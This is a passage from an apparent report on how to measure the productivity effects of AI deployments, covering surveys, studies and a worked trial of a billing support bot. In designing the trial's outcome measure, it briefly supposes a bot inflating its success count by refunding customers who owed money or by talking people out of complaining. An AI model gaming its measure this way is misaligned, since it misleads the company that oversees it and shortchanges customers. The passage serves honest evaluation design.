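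Nine firms in ten reported no impact from AI, but 31 per cent of firms did not use it at all. If those firms all answered "no impact", then about 16 per cent of the firms that did use AI noticed an effect, and their average gain was 0.42 per cent. Many of the users barely used it, and the executives spent about an hour and a half a week with it. Economists quoted in Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) call AI use "wide but shallow", and a survey by the German central bank found that 7 per cent of German companies use generative AI on a large scale, according to EconoTimes' *German companies lag in large-scale AI use, BIS publication says* (2026).

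The average also depends on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. Executives chose from five categories, and Yotzov and colleagues counted "no impact" as zero, a small effect (under 5 per cent) as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent. An executive whose firm gained half a per cent would very likely answer "no impact". If every AI-using firm that gave this answer had gained half a per cent, the real average would have been 0.58 per cent, twice the published one.

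In a second survey from the same winter, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 American finance executives about AI's effects in two ways. One question was how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8 per cent. Others asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, from which the researchers calculated an implied gain:

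$$\text{implied gain} = \text{revenue growth due to AI} - \text{employment growth due to AI}$$

The implied gain averaged 0.6 per cent, a third of the reported gain. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects better quality and revenue that has yet to arrive. It could equally mean that executives overestimate what AI does for output, as the developers in METR's 2025 experiment did. For 2026, the executives' forecasts imply a gain of 1.8 per cent, the same as the gain they reported for 2025. The researchers see this as a possible sign that revenue follows a year later. The forecast comes from the same people whose estimates are in doubt, but it can be checked against their next answers.

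The two surveys' estimates look far apart, at 0.29 per cent over three years and 1.8 per cent in a single year. This may be partly because Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. The implied gain of 0.6 per cent, which also depends on sales, is closer to the 0.29 per cent estimate. Both surveys' estimates are executives' opinions about what would have happened without AI, not measurements of productivity.

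The newest figure comes from the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026), as quoted in Heaton's *Half a per cent in three years* (2026). British firms credit AI with raising productivity by around 0.5 per cent over three years, and the Bank sees "only evidence of a modest AI-driven rise" in productivity growth. The same panel of firms supplied the British answers for Yotzov and colleagues, when the estimate was at most 0.29 per cent, so the figure has nearly doubled in about a year, from a very low base.

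### Denmark's chatbot users

A study from Denmark relies less on opinion. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, including software developers, teachers, accountants and office clerks. They linked the survey answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours, and used difference-in-differences to compare people who took up chatbots with people who did not.

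Two years after ChatGPT launched, the estimated effects of chatbots on earnings, hours and hourly wages were close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who reported large productivity gains, earned no more as a result. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects above 1 per cent and put the average time saved at 3 per cent, or 72 minutes of a 40-hour week.

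This is a much stronger null result than the Wisconsin dropout study's, because the margin of error is narrow. But it covers only pay and hours, and a chatbot could raise output without changing either. If productivity rose by 3 per cent and employers passed a fifth of the gain on to workers, earnings would rise by 0.6 per cent, too little for the study to detect. Hours might not fall either, because 85 per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. The Danish data on firms' revenue ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers could not check whether those other tasks were worth anything.

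Work did change in ways that payroll records don't show. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided an in-house chatbot and trained staff, 28 per cent of workers used a chatbot daily and 19 per cent reported saving over an hour a day. About 17 per cent of chatbot users in workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Some of the new tasks were to check what the AI had written, so they are partly a burden.

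The study also shows how a company can credit or blame AI for a general trend. Employment of young workers in the 11 occupations was falling in Denmark, as in the United States, but it did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. A manager who adopted chatbots and then hired fewer juniors could easily have thought the chatbots caused the drop in hiring.

The results stop in December 2024, before agents that work for hours on their own were common, so they are good evidence about the first two years of chatbots but weak evidence about 2026.

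### Absent, mismeasured or delayed?

Economists and commentators explain these weak overall effects in three ways.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gains are absent | Output per worker stays flat even where firms use AI heavily | Randomised rollouts to whole firms that raise output or profit |
| The gains are real but mismeasured | Customers get better or cheaper products while revenue per worker stays flat | Direct measures of quality, price and volume that stay flat too |
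| The gains are delayed | Firms that invested early in training and new ways of working pull ahead | Those firms still look like the rest at a date set in advance |

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, holds the first view, at least outside the technology industry. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, quotes Slok's verdict of "zero financial payoff" and his supporting data, which show flat revenue per worker and profit margins at large American companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. These data cannot show what revenue per worker would have been without AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu holds a milder version of this view, which Baslandze and colleagues summarise as a gain of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years in total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used).

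Baslandze and colleagues explain the gap between reported and implied gains partly by mismeasurement. Suppose an agency's ten employees write 100 market reports a month and sell them for $1,000 each. With AI they write 110, but competitors have AI too, and the price falls to $909. Revenue per worker is unchanged, although the agency produces 10 per cent more and its customers pay less for each report. Slok's figures would not show this gain. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the *volume* of sales, so an executive who read the question carefully would have reported the increase.

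The third explanation is the *productivity J-curve*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. To benefit from a major technology, firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work. Accountants record the wages paid for this as a cost but do not count the new way of working as something the firm has produced. Say a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it assigns three of them to redesigning its processes around AI. AI makes the other 97 workers 2 per cent more productive:

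$$97 \times 1.02 = 98.9$$

Measured productivity has fallen by about 1 per cent, even though the AI works and the firm is building something of value. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 workers are back at their usual jobs, and each produces 6 per cent more than at the start. Output is now 106, so measured productivity has risen by 7 per cent from its low point. The statistics understate the gain in the first period and overstate it in the second, so a graph of measured productivity looks like a J.

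Humlum and Vestergaard say their findings have the hallmarks of the dip in such a curve, with widespread adoption and heavy investment but no hard economic results yet. Peck notes that factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and that Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. These precedents are less reassuring than they seem, because people remember the technologies that eventually raised productivity, and technologies that never do so also start with years of flat results.

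Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect a delay, but not for accounting reasons. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, large gains should appear first in work such as programming, and better models alone will not speed up gains in other work.

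A gloomier possibility is that some firms never get the benefit. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that an organisation's structure, skills, learning, incentives and goals can shrink AI's productivity gain or cancel it. In their model, AI's potential contribution is multiplied by

$$\Omega = \omega_C \cdot \omega_I$$

where the first factor is how well the hierarchy connects AI specialists with the people doing the work, and the second is how well incentives encourage appropriate use. Both lie between 0 and 1. A firm that scores 0.7 on each gets only 49 per cent of the potential. The paper is a conceptual argument, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure either factor. It does make a prediction that differs from the simple J-curve, though. If the benefits are only delayed, slow firms should catch up once they have reorganised. If Cho and colleagues are right, firms that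 keep a bad structure will stay behind indefinitely.

Of the three explanations, the claim that AI produces no gains at all fits the evidence worst. The experiments with support staff and programmers found real gains in ordinary workplaces. Cebr (2026), an economics consultancy, cites a Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 European and American firms, which found that adopting AI raised revenue per employee. In a European Central Bank survey from June 2026, 56 per cent of workers who used AI said they completed more work, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). Users who did not complete more work most often blamed the extra time spent on review, which has also been a bottleneck for software teams.

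Choosing between the other two is harder, and both may be partly true. The near doubling of the British estimate is consistent with delay, but also with more firms simply starting to use better models. A much better test would be to link the Danish survey to company accounts for 2023 onwards and see whether workplaces that trained staff and redesigned jobs in 2024 have since increased their output more than the others.

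### Two software rewrites

Some recent gains are large enough to see without company accounts. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original was about 535,000 lines long, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

No control group did the same job by hand, but an engineer converting 500 lines every working day, a generous assumption, would need more than four years. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, AI saved months.

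GitHub's rewrite is harder to judge. The company rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

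The engineer's estimate is the only evidence of what the rewrite would have taken without AI, and programmers often misjudge how long work will take. Suppose the team would have been six people at $200,000 a year each, so that a one-year project cost $1.2 million. If the engineer overestimated the work by a factor of four, the team would have cost only $300,000. The AI and three and a half months of the engineer's time cost about $178,000, so the rewrite still saved money unless the supporting team put in more than about seven months of work in total.

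Both cases show that AI greatly reduced the cost of a rewrite. Whether the rewrite was worth having depends on other things, such as whether the new software crashes less or is easier to change, and on what would have happened without AI. If nobody would have rewritten Bun by hand, AI made the project possible but did not save four years of wages, so the benefit is whatever the new version is worth to its users.

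Rewrites also suit AI unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so engineers can run both on the same input and compare the results. Few jobs in a company have such a precise way to check the work, which is the chasm that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe. It would be a mistake to expect similar results in the legal department because Bun's rewrite took 11 days, or to dismiss Bun's result because average productivity has risen by half a per cent.

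### The AI tutor in Sierra Leone

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

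In some ways this is better evidence than the rewrites provide. The researchers measured test scores, which are close to what schools want to improve, and used randomisation to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. The effect is at least three times that of the Tennessee programme in either of its school years. Much of the difference may be because pupils in Tennessee seldom used their tutor, whereas a teacher led the sessions in Sierra Leone.

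The gain of 0.26 therefore came from the tutor and the teachers together, and a school that bought only the tutor might get the Tennessee result. Stronger pupils also gained most, so a school that wants to help those furthest behind should look at their results separately. Google makes the tutor, and eight weeks is too short to show how much pupils will remember a year later. These are reasons to repeat the trial elsewhere, but a school system that dismissed the tutor because most AI pilots supposedly fail would be ignoring one of the better results in education.

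### Why nobody knows the share

None of these figures gives the share of AI deployments that are illusory solutions. Classifying a deployment requires knowing both what the company reported and how the outcome compares with what would have happened without the AI. The surveys record executives' overall impressions, MIT NANDA counted remarks, and the Danish study measured pay and hours but not what each employer claimed for its chatbot. Researchers who evaluate AI agents seldom collect the necessary data either. Of the 84 papers that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reviewed, 83 per cent used technical measures such as accuracy, but only 30 per cent covered any economic effect.

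The share of firms that reported no impact, 89 per cent, does not measure how common illusory solutions are. Some of those firms have dashboards showing rising usage and hours saved, and may well have an illusory solution. Others bought a few licences, expected little and claimed nothing. The 11 per cent that reported an effect could also include illusory solutions, since an executive's belief in a gain is only a reported measure.

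"No impact" also does not mean that AI had no effect. Suppose a firm's sales per employee typically rise or fall by about 6 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to AI. An executive could not see a 1 per cent gain within that variation. Detecting it reliably would require comparing about 560 firms that use AI with as many that don't. Yet if a firm with sales of $50 million sold 1 per cent more with the same staff, it would gain $500,000 a year in revenue, which could easily justify a $100,000 AI bill. If AI reduced sales by 1 per cent, that would be just as hard to notice.

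A null result is informative only when the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The Danish study could have detected a 3 per cent rise in earnings and did not find one, so anyone who promised Danish office workers such a rise from chatbots by the end of 2024 was wrong. An executive who sees no change in one firm's sales has learned much less, because the firm's annual accounts would look the same whether it was wasting its money or making an excellent investment.

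## How can a team test whether its deployment solved the problem?

A company can learn far more about an AI deployment from individual customers' records than from its annual accounts, because it can compare thousands of customers with one another. Suppose a broadband provider is thinking of buying a support bot to deal with billing errors. (All of the provider's numbers are invented.)

### Defining the problem and the outcome

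Before talking to vendors, the provider writes down its aim as "customers' billing errors are corrected within seven days". HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex*, British guidance on trying out policies in small steps, recommends describing a problem specifically enough to guide action but "broad enough to allow space for different solutions". The provider's aim allows for solutions other than a bot. If a third of the errors come from one faulty discount table, repairing the table may be cheaper than any bot. If the provider had written "customers need a 24-hour chat service", any working bot would have met the aim, even if it corrected no bills.

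The provider also needs a measure of success that the bot can't manipulate. Every night, a separate program recalculates each disputed bill from the customer's contract and usage. A bill counts as corrected if the amount charged matches the recalculation within seven days of the customer's first contact. The bot has no access to this program, and the program ignores the bot's conversations. Counting credits would be riskier, since a bot that can issue credits could raise the count by refunding customers who owed the money. The test includes everyone whose bill was wrong when they first made contact, so the bot can't improve its result by talking people out of complaining. A random audit of the recalculated bills checks the program.

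The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong without such a check. Grant officers using an AI fraud detector reject 10 per cent of about 20,000 applications, while officers without it reject 5 per cent of a similar number. Nobody knows which rejections are right, so the evaluators compare the share of rejections overturned on appeal. They find the same share in both groups and conclude that the AI did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications.

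The number of proven mistakes can rise even if the share of rejections overturned on appeal stays the same. If there are 2,000 rejections with the AI and 1,000 without it, and applicants overturn 4 per cent in both groups, they overturn 80 with the AI and 40 without it. The guidance does acknowledge that some wrongly rejected applicants never appeal, and it suggests having separate people recheck decisions. The provider's nightly recalculation serves the same purpose.

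### Setting the rules in advance

The provider runs the program on last year's disputes and finds that staff corrected 68 per cent of wrong bills within seven days. It uses this figure as its baseline and also records how long staff and customers spent on each case. According to UK government guidance, outcomes can change in anticipation of a launch. For example, if experienced billing staff resign when they hear about the bot, a baseline from the following month will be too low and will make the bot look better than it is.

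The customer service director wants more bills corrected on time. The finance director wants lower costs and would accept the same quality. These aims need different rules, and the provider has to decide which rule to use before it sees any results.

If the goal is better service, the provider sets the smallest gain that would justify the bot's cost. It expects fees and integration to cost about $19,000 for every 10,000 customers with a wrong bill, and it plans to keep all its staff. If each timely correction saves about $65 by avoiding complaints and lost customers, the bot has to produce about 300 more timely corrections per 10,000 customers to cover that cost, a gain of 3 percentage points. The provider ends the project if the trial rules out a gain that large.

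If the goal is to lower costs, the team sets the largest loss of timely corrections it will accept. For every 10,000 customers, it hopes to save $20,000 and would give up at most 200 timely corrections (2 percentage points), worth $13,000. The project ends if the trial can't rule out a loss that large, or if there is no saving once all costs are counted.

The provider will also stop the trial halfway through if the bot's group is at least 3 points behind. If the bot made no difference, a deficit that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. The provider won't check every few weeks for a positive result. A team that checks at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first statistically significant difference, has about a 19 per cent chance of finding one even if the bot has no effect, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

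HM Treasury wants teams to agree on their decision criteria before testing because teams may otherwise give early good results more weight than mixed ones. Its *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) also encourages preregistration, publishing the plan before the results exist. A company can get much of the benefit by sending its auditor a dated copy of the plan instead.

### How many customers?

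Let p₁ be the share of bills corrected without the bot and p₂ the share with it. The number of customers needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The first z is 1.96 for a 5 per cent significance level. The second is 0.84 for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. For a rise from 68 to 71 per cent,

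$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.68\times0.32+0.71\times0.29)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}700$$

About 40,000 of the provider's customers get wrong bills each year, so it could fill both groups in just over two months. Detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 34,000 customers per group, or 20 months. This is another reason to decide the smallest gain worth having, since a company that wants to detect any gain, however small, may never finish its trial.

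The provider needs about 8,500 customers per group to rule out a loss of 2 points if the bot makes no difference to quality. It chooses 10,000 per group, which takes six months. Adjusting for baseline information, such as the type of billing error, could reduce the number needed because it removes some of the random variation between customers.

The provider randomly assigns customers, at their first contact, to a group with the bot or a group without it. The analysis keeps everyone in the bot group who was assigned to it, including those who immediately ask for a person. Staff serve the two groups in separate queues. In a shared queue, the bot would free staff to help the other group, so the comparison would understate the bot's benefit.

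During the trial, the bot's queue gets only the staff the provider plans to assign to it after the rollout, which is 60 per cent of the usual hours. If the provider cut staffing only after the trial, it would not learn from the trial how well the bot works with fewer people.

### Reading the result

| | Without the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a wrong bill | 10,000 | 10,000 |
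| Bills corrected within seven days | 6,800 | 6,900 |
| "Resolved by AI" on the dashboard | – | 6,700 |

The gain is 1 point, and its 95 per cent interval is

$$0.01 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68\times0.32}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.69\times0.31}{10{,}000}} = 0.01 \pm 0.013$$

or about −0.3 to 2.3 points.

The dashboard's 67 per cent is useless for this comparison. Between 3,600 and all 6,700 of the customers it counts may have had a correct bill within seven days, depending on how many of the other 3,300 did. A recontact audit would narrow that range. But even if all 6,700 had correct bills, that wouldn't show that the bot helped, because about 6,800 of the 10,000 would have had one without it.

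If the aim was better service, the result doesn't show that the bot succeeded, because the interval includes zero. The interval also excludes the 3 points that the provider needed, so the project ends under the rule set for it. The bot may well have improved service a little, but not enough for that improvement to justify its cost.

If the aim was lower cost at equal quality, the bot may have succeeded. A *non-inferiority* test checks whether something new is worse by more than an agreed margin. The bot passes because its lowest plausible result, a loss of 0.3 points, is well inside the margin of 2. It doesn't need to show a significant gain. The provider could plan to test for an unacceptable loss first and then for a gain, using the same data. It has to set the margin before seeing the result, because any result would satisfy some margin.

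Evaluators often claim equal quality without such a margin. In another of the UK government's hypothetical examples, civil servants with a language model spend 3 hours 15 minutes on a briefing note instead of 4 hours 55. Experts score the notes at 80 per cent, compared with 81 without the model, and the evaluators conclude that the time saving did not lower quality. That may be true, but the example gives no interval for the difference in quality and no largest acceptable loss. If the interval ran from −9 to +7 points, the notes written with the model could be as much as 9 points worse.

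The average may also hide a loss for some customers. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation*, guidance for British police forces, points out that accessibility problems can make public-facing chatbots work differently for disabled or elderly people. If each group in the provider's trial includes 1,000 customers over 75, the trial can measure the bot's effect on them only to within about 4 points either way. The provider would need to include more customers over 75 to rule out a serious loss.

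### The full cost account

The provider still has to check whether the bot saves money. The table gives the costs for 10,000 customers, with staff time at $30 an hour.

| Cost | Without the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time on cases (15 minutes each without the bot; 20 minutes for each of the 3,300 it passes on) | $75,000 | $33,000 |
| Correcting 900 cases that the bot closed wrongly | – | $9,000 |
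| Reviewing 600 of the bot's conversations | – | $3,000 |
| Vendor's fees, at $1 per "resolution" | – | $6,700 |
| Integration ($100,000 over two years) | – | $12,500 |
| Provider's total | $75,000 | $64,200 |
| Customers' time, at $12 an hour | $48,000 | $54,000 |
| Total including customers | $123,000 | $118,200 |

The provider saves $10,800, or 14 per cent. A vendor might multiply 6,700 resolutions by 15 minutes of staff time, subtract the fees and claim a saving of $43,550, which is four times as much. The vendor would be leaving out integration, review and correction, and assuming that the cases the bot passes on take as long as the average case, when they are usually harder. Schwartz and Waters make a similar point about accuracy scores, which can leave out the work of checking and redoing the AI's output.

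The saving assumes that the provider keeps the bot for two years and makes use of the 1,000 staff hours it frees. If the provider changes vendor after one year, integration costs twice as much per customer and the saving becomes a loss of $1,700. The freed hours are worth $30,000 if the provider pays for less overtime or hires fewer people. If the same people stay on the payroll with nothing useful to do, the provider spends $19,200 more than before.

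In that case the relevant figure is the *cost per additional problem solved*:

$$\frac{\text{cost with the bot}-\text{cost without it}}{\text{problems solved with the bot}-\text{problems solved without it}} = \frac{19{,}200}{6{,}900-6{,}800} = \$192$$

This is about three times what a timely correction is worth to the provider. At the top of the interval, with 229 additional corrections, each would cost $84, which is still too much. At the bottom, the provider would pay and get slightly fewer corrections. The ratio isn't useful when a bot costs less and solves more, because it comes out negative.

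With the bot, customers spent an average of 27 minutes on their problem, compared with 24 without it, because some had to come back after the bot closed their case. Valued at $12 an hour, the extra time offsets more than half of the provider's saving. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, counts all effects on people's wellbeing, not only the financial ones, so a public body should include customers' time. A private company may choose not to, but customers who lose time may leave. Other bots might save customers time by sparing them a queue, so the provider has to measure how long customers spend.

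### Who measures, and what to recheck

The person who calculates the outcome should have nothing to gain from a good result. At the provider, this could be an analyst in internal audit with direct access to the billing records. The vendor supplies its logs but doesn't decide which bills count as corrected.

McKinsey's *From promise to impact* proposes making finance responsible for the financial effect, a named process owner for operational measures such as cost per case, and data scientists for technical performance. This works well for routine management, but a process owner who campaigned for the bot would be judging their own project. HM Treasury's summary distinguishes *benefits management*, in which a project team defines, measures and pursues the project's benefits, from *evaluation*, which establishes whether the project caused them. The bot's project team can manage the benefits,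 but the analyst should do the evaluation.

Somebody also needs the authority to act on the result. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the views of more than 250 workshop participants for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found several questions unsettled, including who should monitor a system, who can act on a problem, and what should trigger a new evaluation. Participants also wanted agreement on how large a change in performance should lead to a review.

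A model update is a reason to test again, because the trial tested the old version. The UK government's guidance recommends recording which model an evaluation used and repeating the evaluation after substantial changes. The provider can ask its vendor not to change the model during the trial. For later updates, the provider keeps 500 past disputes with known correct amounts and runs both versions on them before switching. Suppose the new version solves 12 disputes that the old one got wrong, but fails on 30 that the old one got right. A net loss of 18 is too large to attribute to chance, so the provider should delay the update.

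Past disputes can't show how customers will react, so the provider also permanently leaves a random 10 per cent of customers without the bot. This comparison measures the bot's effect to within about 3 points over a quarter and 1.5 over a year. If customers with the bot fall 3 points behind those without it in any quarter, the analyst investigates. If the bot made no difference, this would happen by chance in about 3 per cent of quarters. After an update, the analyst also rechecks staff minutes, wrongly closed cases and fees, since a new version can correct as many bills as the old one but cost more to run.

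### A lighter version for small teams

A firm with 200 billing errors a year can't run this trial, and HM Treasury advises matching the rigour of a test to the stakes and the resources available. A small team can still do the following:

1. Write down the problem, the outcome, the decision rule and the date of the decision on one page.
2. Run 50 old disputes with known answers through the bot before any customer uses it, and stop if it gets many wrong.
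3. Toss a coin for each new customer with a billing error to decide who gets the bot.
4. Check every bill by hand after seven days, and note the minutes that staff spent on it.

After a year, with 100 customers in each group, the firm would know the bot's effect on corrected bills only to within about 13 points either way. It would notice a very large drop, but it couldn't distinguish a bot that corrects 3 per cent more bills from one that corrects 10 per cent fewer, so it couldn't claim equal quality.

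Staff time is easier to measure. If staff minutes per case vary with a standard deviation of 10, the firm can use the same 200 cases to measure the difference to within about 3 minutes, so a fall from 15 minutes to 9 would be clear. The firm could reasonably keep a cheap bot whose mistakes are easy to undo, while admitting that it doesn't know the effect on quality. It should not rely on such a test for decisions that could seriously harm someone.

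A one-week trial can reveal practical faults. HM Treasury describes a British prison that tried a full working week in a single workshop. Staff found that lunch came too early and that some prisoners struggled to get to medical and legal appointments without missing work. The project team said it had learned more in that week than it would have in six months of planning, and spent the next three months fixing the problems. But a week in one workshop could not show whether longer hours reduce reoffending, one of the hopes behind the plan.

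### How published guidance compares

British and American government guidance both recommend starting with the objective. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published as a draft in August 2026, sets out a method for building a custom assessment around an organisation's own goals. The British guidance gives more detail on what to compare the AI with. It advises evaluators to consider a randomised trial first, which is easier with software because an organisation can control who has access. According to HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the British government's main evaluation manual, a full evaluation covers a programme's effect, how it ran, and whether it was worth the money.

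McKinsey also recommends random or staggered rollouts and counting the total cost of ownership, but it is more willing to let a project advance on early signs of use. It asks a pilot to show sound technical performance and "early user pull" first, and financial benefit later. This is reasonable for a cheap pilot that is easy to abandon. It is riskier when each stage adds staff and contracts, because a popular project can grow large before anyone checks the outcome. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in their continuing to invest.

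The UK government's chatbot example is weaker than its general advice. In it, a department replaces an old chatbot with one based on a language model, two months after overhauling its website. The evaluators compare user satisfaction and calls to the help centre before and after the change. Satisfaction rises, calls fall, and they conclude that the new chatbot contributed to both. They support this with surveys, interviews and the timing of the changes, but they don't follow individual users to find out whether their problems were solved. They treat a rise in chatbot sessions per user as a sign of engagement, but people also come back when the first answer didn't help.

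The evaluators chose surveys and interviews because these are good for understanding how the chatbot interacted with the other changes, which the department wanted to know. But because users had to log in before using the chatbot, the department could have given the new version to a random half of accounts and kept the old one for the rest. It could then have checked a sample from each half to see whether people got what they came for. The overhaul would have affected both halves equally.
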